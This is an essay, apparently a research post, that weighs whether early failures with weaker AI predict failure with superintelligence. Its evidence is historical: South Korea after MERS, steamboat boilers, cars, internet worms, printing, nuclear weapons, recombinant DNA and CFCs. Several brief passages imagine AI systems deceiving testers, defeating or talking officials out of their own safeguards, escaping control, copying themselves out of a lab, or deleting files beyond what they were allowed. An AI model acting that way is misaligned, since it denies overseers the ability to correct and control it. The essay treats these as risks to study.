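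Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly faded when they compared advanced economies only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other. A high score seems to be largely a sign that a country is rich and well run.

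Preparation may still have helped. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, which could hide a real effect, and Ledesma and colleagues found a link in their main analysis after allowing for income. But specific preparations for a pandemic clearly made less difference than the people who compiled the index had hoped.

Governments also chose very different strategies. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five places that openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. In 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age, they averaged about two fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while everywhere else averaged 167 more. Four of the five are islands, where closing the border is much easier, and islands in general did better. Even so, a forecaster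 in 2019 would have needed to guess each government's strategy as well as its capacity.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea is a closer match for Hammond's argument, because it handled a small outbreak badly and then faced a much larger danger of the same kind. In May 2015, a traveller returned from the Middle East with MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. According to *Preventive Behavioral Responses to the 2015 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Outbreak*, 186 people caught it, 38 died, and the authorities quarantined 16,693 people. At first the government did not disclose which hospitals were treating MERS patients. This frightened the public and helped the disease spread.

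The outbreak did the sort of damage that Hammond's argument depends on. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* reports a loss of trust so severe that many people thought the national system for preventing epidemics could easily collapse. It also describes South Korea's earlier responses to SARS and H1N1 flu as poor. A forecaster at the end of 2015 would have had good reason to expect another failure.

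Parliament responded by setting up a special committee, which held nine hearings during the outbreak and summoned doctors and hospital directors. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* reports that the government then gave the national disease agency more powers and created emergency centres where full-time epidemiologists worked around the clock. *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea* counts nearly 50 reforms in all.

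When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, South Korean companies developed tests quickly, and the country was soon able to test more than 20,000 people a day at 633 sites, including drive-through clinics. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* attributes the speed to changes made after MERS. In the data Abbey and colleagues used, South Korea had reported 5 deaths per million people by mid-May, compared with 260 in the United States and 495 in Britain.

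Learning seems to have outweighed the damage in South Korea, at least in the first months, but the reforms probably weren't the only reason. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* points out that Koreans already wore masks against air pollution, and that painful memories of MERS made people more willing to follow health advice. New Zealand had even fewer deaths per million by the same date, without a comparable outbreak to learn from. South Korea is also famous because it did well, while countries that learned nothing from a small outbreak get much less attention.

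Learning from earlier outbreaks wasn't automatic, either. South Korea had created a division for public health crises in 2007, after SARS, and had a national plan with phases and assigned roles, but it still bungled its response to MERS in 2015.

Several things made it easier to learn from MERS. The outbreak was frightening but small, everyone could see it, and investigators could trace it to particular hospitals and decisions. The next danger was another coronavirus, and South Korea had almost five years to prepare. Even then, its reforms suited MERS better than COVID-19. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, they concentrated on infection inside hospitals, where MERS had spread, and the government had to extend them when COVID-19 spread through the whole population.

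### Which early failures are worth worrying about?

An early failure is most informative when the later disaster could happen in the same way. If an AI agent deletes a company's files because nobody limited what it could do, the same oversight with a much more capable agent could be catastrophic. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented has also been careless, but that failure is less informative because an unchecked brief would not lead to a loss of control over AI, however capable the chatbot was.

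It also matters whether the same institution will be in charge. If the agency that would have to supervise superintelligence can't get accurate information from AI companies about their present models, that is a direct warning. A school board's failure to decide what to do about AI-written homework is a much weaker sign, because the board will have no part in supervising superintelligence. It is still some evidence, since general government effectiveness was the best predictor of COVID-19 deaths. If schools, courts, tax offices and regulators all handled AI badly in the same few years, it would be reasonable to suspect a common weakness.

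The same institution can have different incentives for handling small and large dangers. A company fixes a chatbot that insults customers because the customers would otherwise leave. It has much less reason to delay a dangerous model if a rival is about to release one and most of the harm would fall on other people. Its good record with rude chatbots is therefore weak evidence that it would handle the dangerous model well. But if it were caught hiding a minor security failure to protect a launch date, outsiders would learn how it behaves when safety conflicts with speed, and that conflict is likely to be sharper with superintelligence.

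The forecasting claim is therefore probably true, but only in a weak form. Early failure is evidence of weak institutions, and weak institutions seem to cope worse with large emergencies. Someone who already knows how well a government works should change their forecast only slightly after one more failure, unless that failure closely resembles the feared disaster. On the causal claim, South Korea shows that an early failure can do a country real damage and still leave it better prepared.

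All of these comparisons are less reliable for superintelligence, for two reasons. First, it could fail in a way that has no smaller version, for instance by deceiving its testers so well that nobody notices anything wrong. A record with weaker AI, good or bad, would then be a poor guide. Second, governments might have too little time to act on what they learn. South Korea had almost five years between its first MERS case and COVID-19. If superintelligence came a year or two after the first serious failure with weaker AI, a government could understand exactly what had gone wrong and still not have finished fixing it.

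## What happened when safeguards came only after a technology had done harm?

The United States took much longer to make steamboats and cars tolerably safe than South Korea took to reform after MERS. Both technologies killed Americans for decades before the government introduced safeguards that worked. Such cases are the best historical evidence against the idea that failing to adapt to weaker AI makes failure with superintelligence likely.

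The dates below are approximate, since harm rarely begins or ends in a single year.

| Technology | Began to spread | Serious harm | Effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (United States) | 1810s | From 1816 | 1852 |
| Cars (United States) | 1900s | By 1913 | From 1966 |
| Internet worms | 1990s | Around 2000 | About 2002–04 |
| Printing press (Europe) | 1450s | From the 1520s | 1555–1648 |

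### Steamboat boilers

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848 (cited in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The boat's main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fire burning to save time. As the water level fell, the fire heated bare metal until it weakened.

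Crews knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but not why, and one popular theory was that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. But they printed only 500 copies of their report, apart from a version in the institute's journal, and few people on the rivers learned of it. The government circulated the findings much more widely in 1849.

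In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the country's first federal safety law. The law gave inspectors no standards to apply, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the law reduced explosions or deaths.

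The U.S. Congress passed a stronger law on 30 August 1852. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That number probably includes deaths on other waters or from other kinds of accident, because data from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

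The new law corrected the main faults of the old one. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed the engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it. Many western boat owners supported the change, partly because they would no longer have to pay for inspections.

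The historian John Burke described this as an unregulated industry failing until the government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues disagree. They measured explosions per person-mile (one person carried one mile) on the western rivers and found that the rate fell by 93% between 1825 and 1851, before the stronger law. Mechanics had been gradually improving the boilers, and by about 1850 many boats had a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock. But traffic grew 36-fold over the same period, so deaths rose from about 30 in 1825 to about 150 in 1851.

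The law of 1852 still seems to have made a large difference. After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, Langlois and colleagues found that the rate of explosions fell by about 65%. The estimated drop in deaths was larger, about 83%, but it is less reliable because a single bad explosion could kill more than a hundred people. Their figures imply about 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier trend had continued.

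Another change at the same time, such as the spread of better pumps, could have caused the drop. Langlois and colleagues tested this by rerunning the analysis as if the law had come in other years. They found no significant drop using 1848 or 1850 and a weaker one using 1854 or 1856, as one would expect if the law was responsible. In an 1853 letter that Scientific American published as *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the law took effect that January. He was hardly neutral, but the data do imply only about ten deaths from explosions in the whole year.

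The period between the two laws is the most interesting part for the causal claim, because the first law's failure made the second one better. People could identify how the first law had failed, and Congress fixed those faults in the second, 14 years later and after a great many deaths.

### Cars

In 1913, the United States had about 1.3 million motor vehicles, and 4,200 people died in car crashes, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Deaths per capita peaked in 1937. Yet the federal government left car safety mostly to the states and a professional association of engineers, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021). In the early 1900s, people widely believed that the most Congress could usefully do was help build better roads.

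In 1966 both houses of Congress voted unanimously to let the federal government set safety standards for cars. No single crash prompted the vote. It followed five straight years of rising death rates, a National Academy of Sciences report on accidental deaths, and *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which Ralph Nader accused carmakers of selling needlessly dangerous cars. By then about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Congress had passed a law within months of the *Moselle* killing 151 people at once, but it waited decades to act on cars, which killed far more people one or two at a time.

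Carmakers then had to add safety belts, shatter-resistant windscreens and steering wheels that absorbed the force of a crash, while road builders put up more barriers and guardrails. The US CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999 Motor-Vehicle Safety* describes the results as rapid, with death rates falling by 1970. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies*.

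Much of this fall might have happened without the law. The rate fell from 18.65 in 1923 to 5.5 in 1966, an average of about 2.8% a year. PBS notes that brakes, lights, tyres and roads improved throughout the century. From 1966 to 2011 the rate fell by about 3.5% a year. If the earlier pace had continued, the rate in 2011 would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.1. That difference amounts to thousands of lives a year, but it is much smaller than the total fall since 1966.

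However, the old pace had not continued, because the rate was rising just before the law. NHTSA, the regulator, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. NHTSA has an obvious interest in a high number, and carmakers might have adopted some of the same equipment anyway. The law's effect is probably large, but nobody can say how large without knowing what carmakers would have done otherwise.

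Even good safeguards took a long time to work. New cars had safety belts by the late 1960s, but only about 11% of people wore them in 1981. The CDC reports that belt use rose to 68% by 1997, after states began to require it. New equipment also spreads slowly because people keep their old cars. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, became standard on one carmaker's vehicles in 1998, but Canis reports that only 22% of cars and other light vehicles had it in 2012.

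The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. The rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the same as in 2011. Most Americans accept these deaths as a consequence of driving, so cars count as a success only if success means keeping harm to a level that society can bear.

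### Internet worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, but worms became a serious public problem around 2000, when ordinary homes and offices were online. The ILOVEYOU worm spread by email in 2000, and Code Red attacked web servers the next year. About a month before Code Red appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, but many people hadn't installed it.

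In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage. They think the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly but completely upset. The industry responded by making software harder to attack. Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 the company began turning on a firewall by default in Windows. Software companies also improved their testing, made fixes easier to install, and paid outsiders who reported flaws.

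Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that nobody solved the problem by restricting access to computers. For years there have been freely available tools that find security flaws far faster than people can. One common kind feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. Attackers can use these tools too, but defenders have often gained more from them because they have better access to the systems they test.

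This is weaker evidence than the boiler data. Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode to argue against restrictions on AI models, and they don't compare the damage before and after the new defences. They also concede that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. Still, the response was strikingly fast compared with the other cases. Companies had a strong motive to act because customers blamed them for insecure products, and they could send repairs over the network the worm had used. Carmakers have to persuade each owner of a car with a dangerous defect to visit a garage. According to Canis, they completed only about 67% of the repairs under recalls between 2010 and 2014.

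### The printing press and Hammond's comparison

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond starts from the assumption that powerful AI in many hands will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". By his account, the press led to civil wars and uprisings, and ultimately drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state.

Printing would have had this effect mainly through the Reformation, the religious revolt that Martin Luther began in 1517. There is good evidence linking printing to the Reformation. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and Luther's writings sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Before printing existed in Europe, the Church had suppressed earlier reformers such as Jan Hus, who was burned at the stake in 1415.

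But cities with more educated people might have been more likely both to get a press and to become Protestant, or to reject Protestantism if the educated people were mostly priests. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) tried to separate the effect of the press from such differences by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg invented his press around 1450. Printing spread from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press for reasons that had little to do with religion. Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. By 1600 the effect had fallen to 29 points, which is also the minimum estimate in the published version (Rubin 2014).

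The method is imperfect because cities near Mainz were also in the Holy Roman Empire, where power was divided among princes and self-governing towns, and the emperor often couldn't enforce Catholicism. Rubin controls for some of these differences but probably can't account for them all. Historians have long disagreed about the connection between printing and the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who thought printing was very important, called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as the child of the press. Rubin's numbers make their dismissal hard to sustain, but printing wasn't enough by itself, since Italy was one of its early centres and remained Catholic.

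The step from the Reformation to war is plausible too, though printing was only one of several causes. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, survey research suggesting that the Ottoman threat to central Europe also mattered. While the emperor was busy with the Ottomans, Protestants had time to become too strong to suppress. He invaded Protestant territory in 1546 and won on the battlefield, but by 1552 a rebellion of German princes had driven him into Italy. According to Rogers State University's *Sociocultural Systems*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing made religious divisions more permanent and so helped start wars.

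Hammond's last step, from war to the modern state, is the most doubtful. The political scientist Daniel Philpott argues that Reformation ideas and religious wars produced the system of sovereign states associated with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Daniel Nexon disagrees, arguing that religious movements that crossed borders and social classes made Europe's patchwork empires harder to govern, and that the result was a crisis with many causes rather than the birth of a new system. Philip Gorski's research gives Hammond some support, though through churches rather than war, because it shows that rulers used the new churches to discipline their subjects and strengthen their governments. Eisenstein thought that printing also helped central governments more directly, by standardising languages. Printing probably did help strengthen states, but it is much less certain that it did so through civil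 war than Hammond's summary suggests.

The eventual safeguards dealt with religious conflict rather than with printing. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let local rulers choose the religion of their territories, and the settlement of 1648 gave them fuller control. Europe as a whole survived the delay, but the Thirty Years' War, fought between the two settlements, killed millions of people.

Society eventually adapted to printing, but the Catholic Church never recovered its religious monopoly. The Church had been one of the printers' best early customers, ordering indulgences and propaganda, and in 1517 it was the institution with the most to lose. If AI is like printing, society might come through well in the end while today's governments permanently lose much of their authority. That would do little to ease Hammond's concern, because he expects those governments to be needed when superintelligence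 arrives.

### Why people survived the delay

With boilers, cars and worms, people could see the harm and tell what had caused it. An exploded boiler left wreckage and witnesses, and an infected computer contained a copy of the worm. The harm also recurred, which gave people more chances to learn. The figures of Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852. The damage from any one accident was limited, since a boiler could kill only the people on or near the boat. Governments and companies also kept the power to act. Congress could refuse a steamboat its licence, and Microsoft could rewrite Windows.

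Printing fits this description badly. People could see the wars, but the contribution of the press was so hard to isolate that scholars were still arguing about it five centuries later. Printing also had the longest delay and the most violence of these cases. Hammond's main concern about AI is gradual damage to institutions, which would look more like the effects of printing than like a boiler explosion. If courts and elections slowly got worse, people would blame politicians, money and each other long before they agreed about the role of AI.

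### What late success means for a forecast

Boilers, cars and worms all began badly and turned out tolerably well, which weakens the forecasting claim. P(E | not L), the share of good outcomes that began with early failure, is therefore probably not small, and the higher it is, the less an early failure predicts a later one.

Suppose that 80% of good outcomes begin with early failure. Then even if every disaster also began that way, observing early failure would multiply the odds of disaster by at most

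P(E | L) / P(E | not L) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

A forecaster who put the chance of disaster at 10% should raise it only to about 12%. The 80% is invented, and nobody can estimate the true figure from these cases, because their safeguards all came late. An estimate would require a fair sample that included technologies with early safeguards.

A short list of successes is also weak evidence that late adaptation usually works. If societies that started badly went on to fail 20% of the time, four successes in a row would still happen about 41% of the time. People are also more likely to remember problems that someone solved, and no one would survive to record a technology that wiped out humanity. The cases do show that a society can recover after mishandling a technology for decades.

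### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

In all of these histories, the later danger was much the same as the earlier one. A boiler in 1852 could explode for the same reasons as a boiler in 1838, so what people learned from the first explosions still applied. Superintelligence might fail in a way that weaker AI never did.

Road deaths and boiler explosions were also state risks, whose harm accumulated year after year, so society had time to improve its safeguards. If superintelligence is a step risk, a single failure could be irreversible, and society would not get to learn from repeated failures as it did from 240 boiler explosions. Opposition to boiler regulation also came from people, such as legislators who thought it violated property rights, and a majority in Congress could outvote them. A superintelligence that opposed its own safeguards might be able to defeat them or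 persuade officials that they were unnecessary.

AI is easier to repair than cars in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, while a carmaker has to wait for owners to bring their cars in. The company loses this advantage with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because it can't recall the copies. It would also lose the advantage if the model had already escaped its control.

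AI could also change much faster than steamboat travel did. Traffic on the western rivers grew about 3.4-fold between the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852. The length of task that AI can complete, as METR measures it, has recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace it grows 3.4-fold in about seven months. The comparison is crude because river traffic and task length measure different things, but a legislature that took 14 years to correct a bad steamboat law would have to work much faster to correct a bad AI law in time.

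## When have safeguards arrived before the worst harm?

Congress learned from boiler explosions, but no government could plan to learn from nuclear wars in the same way. People feared that nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microbes and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer could each lead to an outcome too terrible to let happen even once. They had to act on theory and small warnings, and they did this far better with the ozone-destroying chemicals than with nuclear weapons.

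### Nuclear weapons

The first warnings of a nuclear arms race came before the first bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate international control of the technology. He left the second meeting thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. When the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year later, there was still no agreement on who could build such weapons.

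In March 1946, American experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN that June and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan removed the Soviet veto over punishments. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States could have backed out after that without losing much. The Soviet Union proposed instead that every country destroy its bombs within three months, though only the United States had any. The talks had failed by December.

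Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet nuclear plants. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

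Later safeguards were much more modest. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a soldier or thief who got hold of one couldn't set it off. The United States also shared this technology with the Soviet Union, according to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022). During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages, and in 1963 their governments set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The same year, they and Britain agreed to stop testing bombs in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect from abroad. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested bombs could keep them for the time being, while other members promised not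 to build any.

These measures worked where Baruch's plan had failed because they required much less of the strongest countries. Both superpowers kept their arsenals, and both gained from fewer accidents and fewer nuclear rivals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Trager thinks there might otherwise have been dozens. The failure of 1946 was therefore a poor guide to whether the superpowers could agree on anything, though a better one to whether they would give up the bomb.

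### Adaptation or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly through luck. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation, so war wasn't certain. But neither the hotline nor the locks protected against a government that believed it was under attack.

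The length of the peace says surprisingly little about how safe the world was. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of getting through the 77 years from the first Soviet test to 2026 is

(1 − p)^77

At 0.1% a year, this comes to about 93%, and at 1% a year it is still about 46%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The difference matters a great deal over longer periods. Trager calculates that a 1% annual risk of destruction would add up to more than 99.99% over a thousand years.

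So we can't tell from the absence of nuclear war how much the safeguards helped. Locks on the weapons must have made some kinds of accident less likely, and fewer nuclear states probably meant fewer crises. But the world still depended on the judgment of individuals like Arkhipov and Petrov, which means it had not adapted very well.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a younger scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but asked colleagues about it and then dropped the experiment.

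By 1973, new methods had made such experiments much easier. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these included giving bacteria resistance genes they didn't already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone seems to have obeyed the moratorium, though nobody enforced it.

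About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed on how to resume the paused experiments. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of precaution, such as a more secure laboratory or a strain of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. They ruled out some experiments entirely. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, made similar guidelines a condition of its funding. Companies followed them voluntarily.

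This restraint was easier than nuclear disarmament because the field was small, its leading scientists had raised the alarm themselves, and the main sacrifice was a delay of some months. Self-interest helped as well. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists if their microbes hurt somebody. This frightened the audience, and they produced recommendations the next day. Many also hoped that writing their own rules would keep politicians from writing stricter ones. This mostly worked, but only after what Fredrickson describes as half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and court cases.

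Some scientists thought the effort was unnecessary. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar statement. The feared microbes never appeared, and biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The outcome alone can't settle this, since a sensible precaution against a 5% danger will turn out to be unnecessary 95% of the time. The NIH also relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety came in, which limited the harm from any unnecessary restrictions.

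It is unclear whether the Asilomar precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines microbes escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. These would halve the number of stomach aches from a mild microbe, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than people had believed. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause and agree on rules, but it never tested whether their rules could prevent a catastrophe.

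Other critics thought the agenda was too narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting would not discuss this use. Cobb notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025) that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect a month after the meeting. It had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

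Leaving weapons out probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that the scientists considered accidents in laboratories much like their own and not deliberate harm. Berg, Watson and others noticed that researchers, when judging the risk of accidents, tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Science for the People, a group of left-wing critics, sent a document but nobody to argue for it. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. For AI, self-governance would be better at restraining careless researchers than at stopping a government that wanted a weapon.

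### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Sunlight breaks CFCs apart in the upper atmosphere and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs stay in the air for a century, so if governments had waited for a clear rise in skin cancer, the damage would have continued for decades even if they had then banned CFCs.

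By about 1980 the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned CFCs in most spray cans. This was relatively easy because other gases and simple pumps did the same job cheaply. Producers disputed the science, and the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, a hole that nobody had predicted.

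Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about two weeks before researchers announced strong evidence from flights over Antarctica that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved, and by 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs.

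It helped that a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in around five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fight a ban, and DuPont preferred rules that also bound its foreign rivals.

Compliance with the ban on CFCs is unusually easy to check because the gases mix into the air everywhere. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

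Controls on CFCs came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole but well before the worst harm. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the controls and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone layer by 2065. With the controls in place, scientists expect the Antarctic hole to recover at around that time. But some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

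### How the most advanced AI compares

| | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | CFCs, 1987 | Most advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two main powers | A small field with one main American funder | A few large producers | A handful of companies and two superpowers, but many users of open-weight models |
| Ease of checking | Hard without intrusive inspections | Easy in funded laboratories, hard in secret ones | Easy from air samples | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
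| Cost of restraint | Giving up a decisive weapon | Months of delay | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved | Lost income and perhaps military advantage |
| Agreement on the science | Strong | Weak | Growing but incomplete | Weak on superintelligence |

The leading AI companies seem few enough to manage, but their lead may not last long. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts around five, perhaps as few as two and at most a dozen. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model that finds serious security holes in widely used software, it estimated that others, including makers of open-weight models, would match it within six to 18 months. After that, an agreement among five companies would leave out most of the people able to misuse the capability.

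Checking compliance is harder for AI than it was for CFCs, and probably harder than for nuclear weapons. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but might not notice that a company had found a much better way to train a model on them. A closer inspection could expose the company's secrets to its rivals. The same problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and better software for inspectors would solve only part of it.

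In the earlier cases, how much governments had to give up by holding back seems to have mattered most, and agreement on the science mattered less than one might expect. The superpowers built thousands of atomic bombs even though everyone knew what one could do. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole. This is somewhat encouraging, since experts may not agree about superintelligence until someone builds it.

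Holding back on AI seems to mean giving up a lot. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Substitutes are also harder to find. People who bought hairspray didn't care which gas was in the can, but the capability people want from the most advanced AI may be what makes it dangerous.

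Ferguson thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it suspected that any limits would keep it there. The measures of the 1960s are a more promising model. AI companies and governments could protect models from theft, or warn one another about accidents, without giving up the technology. These steps would be worth taking, but like the locks and the hotline, they would leave most of the danger in place.

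### What the historical record leaves out

Having few producers and available substitutes helped countries act early on CFCs, but these conditions aren't enough by themselves. Leaded petrol had both. Health experts warned against it in the 1920s, one American company dominated the supply of the additive, and engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job. The United States still didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s. Comparisons like this one start from cases that people already know turned out well or badly, so they can make the conditions behind a success look more decisive than they were.

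A fairer test would start with a list of every technology that serious experts once predicted would cause a catastrophe, whether or not one happened. Some of those dangers would have been imaginary, and most people have forgotten them. Others would have been real, but safeguards prevented the harm so well that the warnings now look foolish. Nobody has a complete list, so nobody knows how often early safeguards succeed.

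Even a complete list would leave out any technology that killed everybody, because no one would be left to record it. Suppose a thousand civilisations each invent something with a 50% chance of wiping them out. About 500 survive, and the historians in every one of them find that their civilisation has never gone extinct. They would find the same if the risk had been 1%, so they can't tell from this record which risk they faced.

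Philosophers disagree about how far this argument goes. Some reply that a person is more likely to be alive if the risk was low, so being alive is some evidence of safety. The problem is also much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. Most nuclear wars would probably leave some, so the lack of one since 1945 is real, though weak, evidence about the risk of nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that would leave no survivors, which is what many people fear from superintelligence.

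Near misses partly avoid this problem because people survive to describe them. Incidents that injured no one helped predict deaths in American mines, and a false alarm in a nuclear bunker can be similarly informative. But some near misses are kept secret. The public didn't learn what Petrov had done until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If an AI system tried to copy itself out of a laboratory and failed, the attempt would be some of the best evidence about the danger, but only if the company reported it.

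## How well has society adapted to AI so far?

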